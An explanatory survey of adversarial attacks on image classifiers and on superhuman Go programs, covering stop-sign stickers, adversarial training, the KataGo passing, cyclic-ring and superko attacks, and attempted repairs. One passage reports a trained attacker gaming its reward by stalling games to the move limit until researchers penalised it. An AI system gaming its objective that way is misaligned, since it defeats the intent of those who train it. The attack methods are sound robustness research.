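### Fewer labels and simpler pictures

All of these explanations can apply to a narrow task. The simplest classifier in Goodfellow and colleagues' study only had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It is a linear model like the hand-worked one, so a single gradient step finds the worst change exactly. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. The budget was large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but a digit's pixels are nearly all either ink or paper, and people could still read the altered digits easily.

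The same happens with color photographs. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined sorted images into ten classes with 94.78 percent accuracy, which fell to zero under attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested an undefended face-identification network that was 95.8 percent accurate on ordinary photographs. Under an attack with a budget of about 8 brightness levels, it labeled none of 1,024 photographs correctly. Szegedy and colleagues even fooled a classifier that only had to decide whether a picture showed a car.

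An attacker who isn't limited to small changes can also use images unlike those the classifier was meant to handle. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures that people saw as static or abstract patterns but that networks labeled as familiar objects with very high confidence. Because the networks were so confident, the safeguard of ignoring a classifier when it is unsure would not catch these pictures. However, classifiers are trained to tell kinds of objects apart, not to tell objects from nonsense, so these pictures are weaker evidence than altered photographs of how well a classifier recognizes real objects.

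Small changes to physical objects can also fool a classifier. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Because they could not set pixel values directly, they searched for one pattern that would cover only small areas of the sign and work across many photographs of it. Their classifier classified the altered sign as a speed limit sign in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8 percent of video frames filmed from a moving car. The stickers were plainly visible, but a driver would probably take them for graffiti. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a classifier they had trained themselves, not a complete car, which might also use a map or compare successive frames.

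### Bird or bicycle

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), a group from Google Brain and OpenAI, proposed a contest to build a program that could tell a bird from a bicycle. This task is about as narrow as image recognition gets, and existing methods could already do it perfectly on held-out photographs. The organizers used only pictures that every human labeler had found obvious, so that nobody could blame a mistake on an ambiguous image.

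A defender's program could label a picture "bird" or "bicycle," or abstain. It had to label at least 80 percent of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, which ruled out abstaining on everything, but it could abstain on any picture an attacker submitted. Defenders had to publish their code and trained parameters. Attackers could submit any picture, made by any method, as long as the human judges agreed unanimously that it showed a bird or a bicycle. A single confident wrong answer broke the defense. The first program to survive 90 days would win half the prize money, and the other half would go to attackers who broke defenses.

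This is a worst-case standard, but it is lenient in one respect, because a program could pass by recognizing that it was uncertain, even if it couldn't identify the bird. The standard also removes the limit on how much an image can be changed. Brown and colleagues noted that a network trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone rotates the picture slightly.

The organizers planned to open the contest only after defenders had beaten a warm-up round of three fixed attacks, two that adjusted pixels and one that rotated and shifted the picture. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues took up the task in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They trained a network to withstand both pixel and spatial changes, and showed it correctly labeling pictures in which the attack had given bicycles visibly birdlike features and birds bicycle-like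 ones. This was real progress, but against attacks like those in the warm-up. Brown and colleagues had warned that many defenses would work against the three fixed attacks and fail against others, so the main prize depended on attackers who could study each defense and invent new attacks.

### Training on attacks

The network that Zhang's group built is an example of adversarial training, the most widely used defense. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried it in 2014. They trained their digit reader on equal parts ordinary digits and digits altered by the one-step attack, and kept making new altered digits as the network changed. Its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, and its error rate on ordinary digits fell slightly too. When it mislabeled an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4 percent.

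Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average of the *worst nearby* loss small:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

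The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change *δ* within the budget that most increases the loss on this picture. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing parameters that keep that loss low. To train the network, developers take a batch of photographs, run the iterated attack on each one against the current parameters, and then adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. They repeat this for every batch, so the attacks are updated as the network changes. With ten attack steps per picture, which is typical, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

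The inner maximum is only approximate because the attack finds a bad change within the budget, not necessarily the worst one. The finished network has therefore learned to withstand the attacks its developers could run.

Robust networks are also usually less accurate on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On unaltered pictures, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the budget for altering pictures was half as large. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, the average gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when counting only exact matches of design. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about faint but predictive patterns, some loss is expected, because adversarial training stops the network from using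 information that helped it.

The maker of the road-sign classifier faces an awkward choice. Suppose adversarial training lowered the classifier's accuracy from 99 to 93 percent. The car would then misread seven signs in a hundred instead of one, on every drive, in exchange for resisting an attacker who might never appear.

### The best scores so far

Researchers compare robust classifiers on a public leaderboard, RobustBench. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts a picture as correctly labeled only if the network withstands all four. The resulting score, robust accuracy, is an upper limit because a better attack might succeed where these fail. The table lists the top network in each category, as Bunzel found it in July 2026, and the most accurate ordinary network for comparison. The budget is the largest change allowed to any color value, on a scale of 255.

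| Benchmark | Budget | Robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Under attack, the best network on the list still fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures, even though the task has only ten classes. The top three networks all use *MeanSparse* (2024), a technique Amini and colleagues apply after adversarial training. It blocks small variations in the network's internal signals around their average values, which leaves an attacker fewer variations to exploit. The newest network on the leaderboard also dates from 2024.

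More computing power makes classifiers more robust, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial images and fitted curves to the results. Their best network reached 73.7 percent accuracy on adversarial images, 3 points above the previous approach they had built on. The curves level off at about 90 percent. Matching human performance by scale alone would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

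The limit of 90 percent was partly due to a fault in the test. Three people labeled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network, and on average they got only about 64 percent right. Some of the pictures had become blurs, and in others the attack had turned one animal into a passable picture of another, so the official label was no longer right. If people would have correctly labeled all the pictures that hadn't fooled the network, their overall score would be 90.5 percent. After Bartoldson and colleagues removed 727 pictures as invalid, the network scored 79.5 percent and people an estimated 96.5 percent. The three raters were members of the research team, and the attacks had targeted the network, not them, so these figures are a rough guide to how many pictures remain recognizable. The faulty pictures don't explain the remaining 17-point gap between the network and people.

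Greater scale has also made large general-purpose vision models only modestly more robust. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 study of models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, found that a tenfold increase in training data reduced the success rate of attacks by about 3.2 percent on average, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by about 13.4 percent. People still did better than the models. The study's attacks did not use gradients, so they were weaker than those on the leaderboard.

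All the leaderboard figures concern small changes to pixel values. An attacker can instead shift a picture's colors while keeping its brightness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that this method can push a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10 percent. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and that the models did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

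In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator, rather than starting from photographs, to produce 1,008 pictures. Each picture made two robust ImageNet networks confidently choose different labels, such as "lion" and "golden retriever." Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time. Each human answer had to match one network and contradict the other, so the average had to be near 50 percent. The result therefore mainly shows that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgment than the others. The researchers made a fairer comparison with 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with a given person 67.3 percent of the time on average, while two people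 agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time.

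## How did weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

The best Go programs play far better than any person, but researchers have trained a program that beat one of the strongest of them in almost every game, even though beginners can defeat the researchers' program. Go's rules settle which moves are legal and who has won, so there is little room to dispute these results. People can more easily disagree about what an image classifier should have answered, especially when an attack has blurred the photograph.

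### The rules that matter

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group, so one move can remove forty stones. Go players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it. Players often leave a dead group on the board until the end instead of capturing it.

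A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. When people play, they then agree on which stones are dead, meaning unable to avoid capture, and remove them. Each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. The Tromp-Taylor rules, written for computers, do not remove dead stones before scoring. Under them, an empty area counts for Black only if it touches no white stones, so a single dead white stone can stop a large empty area from counting for Black. The version of these rules used to train the program KataGo removes dead stones only where an algorithm can prove that the surrounding group would survive even if its owner never moved again.

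### How KataGo learns and chooses a move

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a free program that learned without any human games. Its neural network takes a position as input and produces two main outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and the value estimates who will win.

KataGo then searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. To decide where to add the next one, it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move *c* with the highest total of

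*V(c)* + 1.1 × *P(c)* × √*N* / (1 + *N(c)*)

*V(c)* is the average value of the positions examined after move *c*, *P(c)* is the policy's probability for *c*, *N(c)* is the number of times the search has tried *c*, and *N* is the number of tries for all moves. Suppose that after 100 tries, one move has a value of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 80 tries, for a total of about 0.67. Another has a value of 0.55, a probability of 0.1 and 4 tries, for a total of 0.77. The search looks at the second move next, because its value is nearly as high and the search has tried it far less often. The number of positions KataGo examines before making a move is called its number of visits. KataGo usually plays the move that it tried most often.

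The network starts out random, so its first games against itself are random too. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusts the policy toward the moves that the search ranked highest and the value toward the actual results. Because searching improves on the network's first guess, the network has slightly better moves to learn from each time. Wu's main run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers later contributed computing power to a much longer run. By the time researchers attacked it, KataGo had trained on about 57 million games, using the equivalent of one V100 graphics processor running for at least 43 years.

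In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated KataGo's strength with different amounts of search. Without search, it played about as well as a top-100 European player. Above 128 search visits per move, it was superhuman. At 512, its estimated rating was more than 600 points above that of the world's best player, which means it should win about 97 percent of games between them. These ratings are approximate because they rely on chains of comparisons between programs and people, but nobody disputes that KataGo is far stronger than people in ordinary play.

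### Why Go looked safe

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to attack. A Go player never has more than 362 options (the 361 intersections and a pass), and a computer can determine the result of a finished game exactly. Training also pits the program against an opponent that is trying to win, so it resembles the adversarial training that developers use on image classifiers. Mathematicians have proved that in idealized forms of self-play, the players approach a strategy no opponent can exploit. Hobbyists and professionals had been playing against KataGo and studying with it since 2019, and as far as the group knew, none had used the weaknesses it later found.

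There were still reasons for doubt. Although each turn offers few options, Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and no program can visit more than a tiny share of them. In self-play, KataGo also faces a copy of itself. If the network misjudges some kind of position, both copies make the same mistake, so nothing leads either one to steer the game there. The training games then contain few examples that would correct the mistake.

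An earlier paper, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), tested programs that had learned through self-play to control simulated robots in physical games. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of the time. A new blocker, trained solely to beat this particular runner, won 86 percent of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over or ran badly.

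The runner lost because of how it reacted to seeing the fallen blocker, not because the blocker was physically in its way. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of the time. Strange behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of the time, although such opponents won 30 to 50 percent of the time in a penalty-kick game. The fallen blocker had learned strange behavior that worked on this runner, in less than 3 percent as many training steps as the runner had taken. Gleave and colleagues called such a strategy an adversarial policy, meaning a way of playing trained to make one opponent, called the victim, play badly.

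The runner did not learn during the attack. Gleave and colleagues point out that this is realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Drexler counted this practice among the advantages of AI services, but it also helps attackers. Because a frozen model's strategy doesn't change, an attacker can treat its replies as part of the environment and train against them for as long as necessary.

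### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues applied this idea to Go. They gave their attacking program gray-box access to KataGo, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's parameters. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

The attacker had its own small network, which started out random and used about a fiftieth of the computation KataGo's network needed to evaluate a position. It learned from games against the frozen KataGo, but only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. A random player would lose every game against a superhuman one, so the researchers began with weak early versions of KataGo. Once the attacker was winning more than half its games, they moved it to a stronger version. Later they also gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

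The researchers also changed the attacker's search. KataGo's search models the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo does. At the victim's turns in the search tree, the attacker instead sampled a move from the probabilities given by the victim's network. The attacker could therefore favor a plan with an obvious refutation if KataGo was unlikely to play that refutation. This only approximated the victim's play, because it left out the victim's own search. A more faithful version ran that search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplied the computation by the number of visits in the victim's search, so the researchers mostly used the approximation.

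Someone could also beat KataGo by training a better Go player. To rule that out, Wang and colleagues wanted a circle of results in which the attacker beat KataGo, KataGo beat a third player, and that player beat the attacker.

### Winning by passing

The first successful attacker took one corner of the board and scattered stones over much of the rest. By human standards the attacker was losing badly, since KataGo surrounded nearly everything and the scattered stones were dead. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. The attacker won because the computer rules left the dead stones on the board, where they kept the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory, while the attacker's corner counted in full.

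Against KataGo without search, this attacker won 99.9 percent of its games. Training it took about 20 days on one V100 processor, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. In 247 of 250 sampled games, KataGo passed and lost. After its last stone, its network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. In fact, KataGo was one pass away from losing by an average of 86 points.

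KataGo made a real mistake under rules it had trained on, though a Go player might call the loss a technicality, since no human referee would have given the attacker the win. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, these rules were at least as common in its training as any other set, and the researchers had turned off the options that make it pass as people do. The attack stopped working when KataGo examined as few as 32 positions per move.

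The researchers then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside territory that was provably its own. The passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, which was about as strong as the original in normal play. But the rule created a small weakness. Sometimes two groups are locked in a standoff where whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs against the patched KataGo.

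### The ring

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched version, and the attacker found a deeper weakness. In one example game against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the attacker opened so poorly that KataGo's network estimated its own chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began a small square of stones that any good player would consider dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74, the attacker slowly built a second wall outside KataGo's, until KataGo's stones formed a ring with enemy stones both inside and outside.

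KataGo could still have saved the ring, and the game, with one simple move. The team's Go expert thought a player with a few months' experience might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere, and at move 189 the attacker made the capture unavoidable. KataGo had been far ahead, but losing so many stones at once lost it the game.

Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack, after the closed loop of stones. They trained the attacker on the patched KataGo but also tested it on the original, with these results:

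| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 percent. But a hopelessly outclassed player should win almost no games. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

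Training the cyclic attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo, far more than the passing attacker required. Most of that computation was used for the victim's searches, and the attacker played less than 2 percent as many training games as KataGo had. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 percent as much computation as KataGo, won 94 percent of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

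The attacker gives up most of the board to build its trap, so it tends to win or lose by large margins. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the project's website, lists eight games against KataGo at ten million visits. The attacker won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It also needs room to build the trap, and on boards smaller than 12 by 12 it built no rings and won no games.

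### Certain of winning until the last move

In games that KataGo went on to lose, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the attacker captured the ring. The attacker's estimates were less extreme and changed much more gradually. An operator monitoring KataGo's estimate would usually have seen no sign of trouble until it was too late.

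David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network overcounts the liberties of groups that form a ring. To judge whether a group is safe, the network counts its liberties by passing information from each point to its neighbors, layer after layer. Around a ring, the information returns to where it started. If the network doesn't detect that it has already counted those liberties, it counts them again and rates the ring as very safe when it may be about to die.

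Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea with pairs of positions that differed only in the color of one stone. Changing that stone broke a ring without altering which groups were safe, what the best move was or who was ahead. The network's evaluation still changed dramatically, and a few of its internal signals changed across the whole board. When the ring was already broken, a similar change had no such effect on those signals. This is good evidence that the closed loop triggers the mistake, but the claim that the network double-counts liberties remains a hypothesis.

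More search helps to some extent, because a program that looks far enough ahead will find the capture. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But the search depends on the network, whose policy guides which moves the search examines and whose estimates are averaged to give the value of each move. If the network overrates the ring in every position along a line of play, examining more of those positions mostly repeats the error until the search reaches the capture.

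The attacker learned to set up captures too many moves ahead for KataGo's search to find in time. In games it won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, it captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In games it won at ten million visits, the average was 8.4. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits to choose a move. It chose a losing move in all five.

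### Beginners, experts and other programs

The attackers are bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and according to *Human games*, another page on the project's website, he beat the passing attacker by more than 250 points in each of two games. The cyclic attacker also played over 2,300 games against the public on an online server in a month and earned a novice's rank of about 17 kyu. In all these games the attackers chose their moves as if they were playing KataGo, which put them at a disadvantage. The team doubted that a better model of human players would have helped much, because the attacks worked poorly even on some other versions of KataGo.

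The circle that the researchers were looking for was therefore complete. The attacker beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

The attack worked only occasionally against two other superhuman programs. Without further training, the cyclic attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). It was still predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs often replied differently. These win rates are still higher than those of the best human players, who win almost no games against these programs.

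A person could adapt better than the attacking program. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then built rings without help from a computer. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero playing with 100,000 visits each. On the online server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest available there at the time. In the game he lost, he also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

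Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after letting it start with nine stones on the board. With that advantage, a top professional would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used rings against several more programs, so a player can learn the idea from one program and use it against another without memorizing a particular sequence of moves or having access to the victim's network.

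### Ordinary strength, ten years after AlphaGo

A match in July 2026 tested KataGo against a person who simply plays well. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it in Seoul and received a two-stone handicap in each. He had five hours per game plus extra time. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move, and was not allowed to calculate while Shin was thinking.

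Shin lost the first game. He told reporters that KataGo's opening had made all his preparation useless within two moves, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News). A slight error at move 90 then cost him the rest of his lead. He won the second game by 4.5 points. His two handicap stones were worth about 17 points, and he chose a long, well-studied opening to leave less of the board open, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the third game he avoided fights, built up territory and won by 11.5 points, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha).

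Even in the two games he won, Shin lost part of his head start. The result was still an achievement, because KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals who received two stones. It also suggests that the best human player, at his best, needs roughly a two-stone handicap.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Pelrine's wins. The Korean reporter 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more carefully called him the first player to beat KataGo in an official game and noted his two-stone handicap.

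Shin received two stones and won narrowly overall, while Pelrine, a much weaker player, won after giving his opponent nine. The comparison is loose because Pelrine played an older bot and KataGo's developers have since trained it on rings. But the gap is far too large for differences in ordinary skill to explain.

A month after the match, Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, drew attention to the second way of winning. He said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be an idiot. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet Sanyan (三言财经), he described researchers using a very weak AI to beat a strong one, and people then copying its chaotic style well enough to win after giving the program nine stones. He called this exploiting a bug rather than winning through real strength, and said he would have beaten AlphaGo if he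 had known about it.

Ke's account broadly matches the research, but it makes the method sound too easy. Wang and colleagues tried several simple kinds of bad play, such as random moves, moves along the edge and mirroring the opponent's moves. None worked well once KataGo examined at least four positions per move. Beginners who play badly also lose to KataGo. The attacker played badly in a particular way that took a million training games to find. Ke's remark about AlphaGo is a guess, but a reasonable one given how many programs have turned out to share the weakness.

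### Legal moves, unfamiliar positions

Every move in these games was legal. The rules of Go define exactly which positions can occur, and the ring is one of them, so KataGo's developers cannot say that they never meant the program to handle it, as developers could for the stop sign with stickers. But the ring was outside, or at the far edge of, the range of positions KataGo trained on, because closed loops that decide the game are very rare when good players face each other.

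The attacker also had less control over its victim's input than someone who alters a photograph, because about half the stones on the board are KataGo's own and the attacker could reach only positions that KataGo's replies allowed. Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand that would not arise in a normal game. Black can win it by following one easy rule, yet KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40 percent of the time as Black. The ring is more troubling than this position because KataGo helps to build it.

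A long record of wins is weak evidence that a Go program can handle rings of stones, just as random tests are unlikely to find one mislabeled picture in a billion. An attacker can aim for a ring in every game, and the one that Wang and colleagues trained nearly always built one. Their expert examined ten games that the attacker lost and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in each.

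## Could the weakness in Go programs be trained away?

After researchers discovered the cyclic attack, KataGo's developers added rings of stones to its training, and within months the original attacker was losing almost every game. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. They could still train a new attacker that won most of its games against each repaired program, at least when the program searched only a moderate amount.

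There were good reasons to expect training to fix the weakness. A ring is easy to recognize, and people can explain to a novice how to defend against it. The attacker's stones inside the ring have few liberties, so KataGo only has to capture them before the attacker captures the ring. Robust image classifiers tend to be worse at ordinary pictures, but Go has no similar trade-off, because handling rings correctly is part of playing well.

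Tseng and colleagues judged the repairs by three standards. A robust program should not lose through blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. An attacker that beats it should take a lot of computation to train. Extra search should quickly overcome any remaining weakness. They measured computation in GPU-days, the work one V100 graphics processor does in a day. Their attackers used the method of Wang and colleagues and examined 600 positions per move.

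### Practice on hand-made rings

KataGo starts about 14 percent of its training games from chosen positions that rarely arise when it plays itself. In December 2022, its developers began using this technique against the cyclic attack, starting 0.08 percent of training games from hand-written positions with complete or partly formed rings. KataGo played both sides, and its network learned from the results which groups survived. As online players discovered other kinds of ring, the developers added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

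By May 2023, the network beat the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues resumed training the attacker against this network, the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, which had practiced on rings for more than twice as long. Against the strongest network of December 2023, a retrained attacker won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. The attacker built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because the repair had left fewer shapes that worked.

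In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attacker's games to the program's training. The attacker's win rate against the May 2024 network had fallen to 3 percent at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring and beat the May network in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. They started from the attacker that Wang and colleagues had already retrained, so the new one needed only 293 more GPU-days of training, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo itself.

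The oblong ring also worked against the December network. At 65,536 visits it won 35 percent of games, more than the attacker trained specifically for that network did. That earlier attacker had converged on one narrow shape without finding a better one.

### A gift of two stones

Another attacker exploited a weakness that didn't involve rings. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started its training from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to build rings. It won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although that network is superhuman at 64 visits. Training the attacker took 6 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

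The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo adds a stone to one of its own, which lets the attacker capture both with a single move. Normally, KataGo could then recapture by taking the attacker's stone. But the attacker has arranged the board so that recapturing would recreate the position before KataGo added its stone, making the move illegal. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo.

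KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. Even without superko, KataGo would have gained nothing by giving up the two stones.

During its training, the attacker also learned to drag games out with repeated captures until they reached the limit of 900 moves. At one stage it did this in 59 percent of games. The researchers worried that the attacker would stall in positions that counted as wins only because play had stopped. They began counting stalled games as losses, then penalized them more heavily than any ordinary loss, and the stalling ended.

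More search protects KataGo from the gift attack much better than from rings. Training on gift positions also helped. After the developer added them, the attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The developer also found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the weakness probably wasn't a side effect of the work on rings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

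Tseng and colleagues' second defense was nine rounds of adversarial training, the method developers use on image classifiers. They began with the undefended KataGo network of 2022 and the original cyclic attacker. In each round they first trained the network, which played 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to keep its general skill. Then they froze the network and retrained the attacker until it won most games at a chosen level of search or they reached their compute limit.

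The network quickly learned to defend against each new attacker, winning more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits. It also continued to beat earlier attackers, whose games were still in its training data. But its win rate rarely reached 100 percent, even though the attackers played badly by ordinary standards.

The ninth attacker, trained against the final network, won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Its training used 26 percent as much computation as the network's, if both totals include the computation used to train the earlier attackers. The network had not yet trained against this attacker, and would probably have learned to beat it in a tenth round. In the previous eight rounds, it had learned to beat the earlier attackers, but each time the next attacker could still beat it.

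All nine attackers built rings and differed mainly in what they put inside: a small living group in the first round, a very large group in the second, and a compact diamond in the ninth. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who knew how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all. The network's skill carried over much less well from one attack to the next.

An outside attacker would not have taken part in the nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker directly against the final network, starting from the early version that built no rings. With less than 5 percent of the computation the network had used, it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. Its attack also relied on a ring, this time one held together by bamboo joints, pairs of stones with a gap between them. These links are normally safe, because if the opponent plays in one gap, the owner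 can play in the other. At the end the attacker threatens to cut one of the links, KataGo protects it, and the attacker captures the whole ring on the next move.

At 4,096 visits, however, this attacker won only 4 percent of games. Another new attacker, which passed on its first few turns, won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096. Both searched slightly more than KataGo at the lower setting, but that doesn't explain their success. When Tseng and colleagues cut the search of these two and the gift attacker to 64 visits, each still won more than half its games against a victim using 512.

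The repaired network was much harder to attack when it searched more. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether training the attacker for longer would have overcome this. The original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

The repair also made the network weaker in ordinary games. At 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired network won 66 percent of its games against the final repaired one, which was still clearly superhuman.

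### A different kind of network

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which had all lost games involving rings of stones, used convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network combines information from a point on the board with information from nearby points. David Wu had suggested that the network might therefore learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, one that fails for very large groups.

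For their third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into squares of 2 by 2 points and lets each square use information from all the others in every layer. They trained the transformer entirely on its own games so that it could not learn flaws from KataGo's. After 563 GPU-days of training, it was weaker than KataGo, but it won two of three games against professionals. At 65,536 visits, its estimated rating was slightly above the highest any person had achieved.

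The program still lost to attacks that used rings of stones. An attacker that Tseng and colleagues retrained for 409 GPU-days won 78 percent of games against it when it used 65,536 search visits per move. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits.

The transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13 by 13 boards, and it misjudged a ring that the researchers built by hand on an 11 by 11 board. This suggests that the weakness didn't arise simply because 16 layers were too few to follow a ring around the board. If that were the cause, the transformer should have done much better on smaller boards, where there is less to follow. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper network would overcome the weakness.

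They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way for comparison. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they got stronger at Go. The convolutional one became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer design may have helped a little.

A mixture of the two designs did better, although in an easier test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ResTNet, which alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers trained ResTNet and a purely convolutional network on the same million games between strong human players. Both networks played the original cyclic attacker from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The attack succeeded 70.4 percent of the time against the convolutional network and 23.9 percent against ResTNet. Since the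 training games were the same, the improvement must come from the design.

Ju and colleagues also tested how well both networks predicted who would own each point at the end of such games, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07 with ResTNet. This is a large improvement from a poor starting point, since a network that predicted 0 everywhere, meaning undecided, would score about 1. The attacker also had not trained against ResTNet. Repairs to KataGo had looked even better against the original attacker, but failed once the researchers retrained the attacker.

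### Why rings keep working

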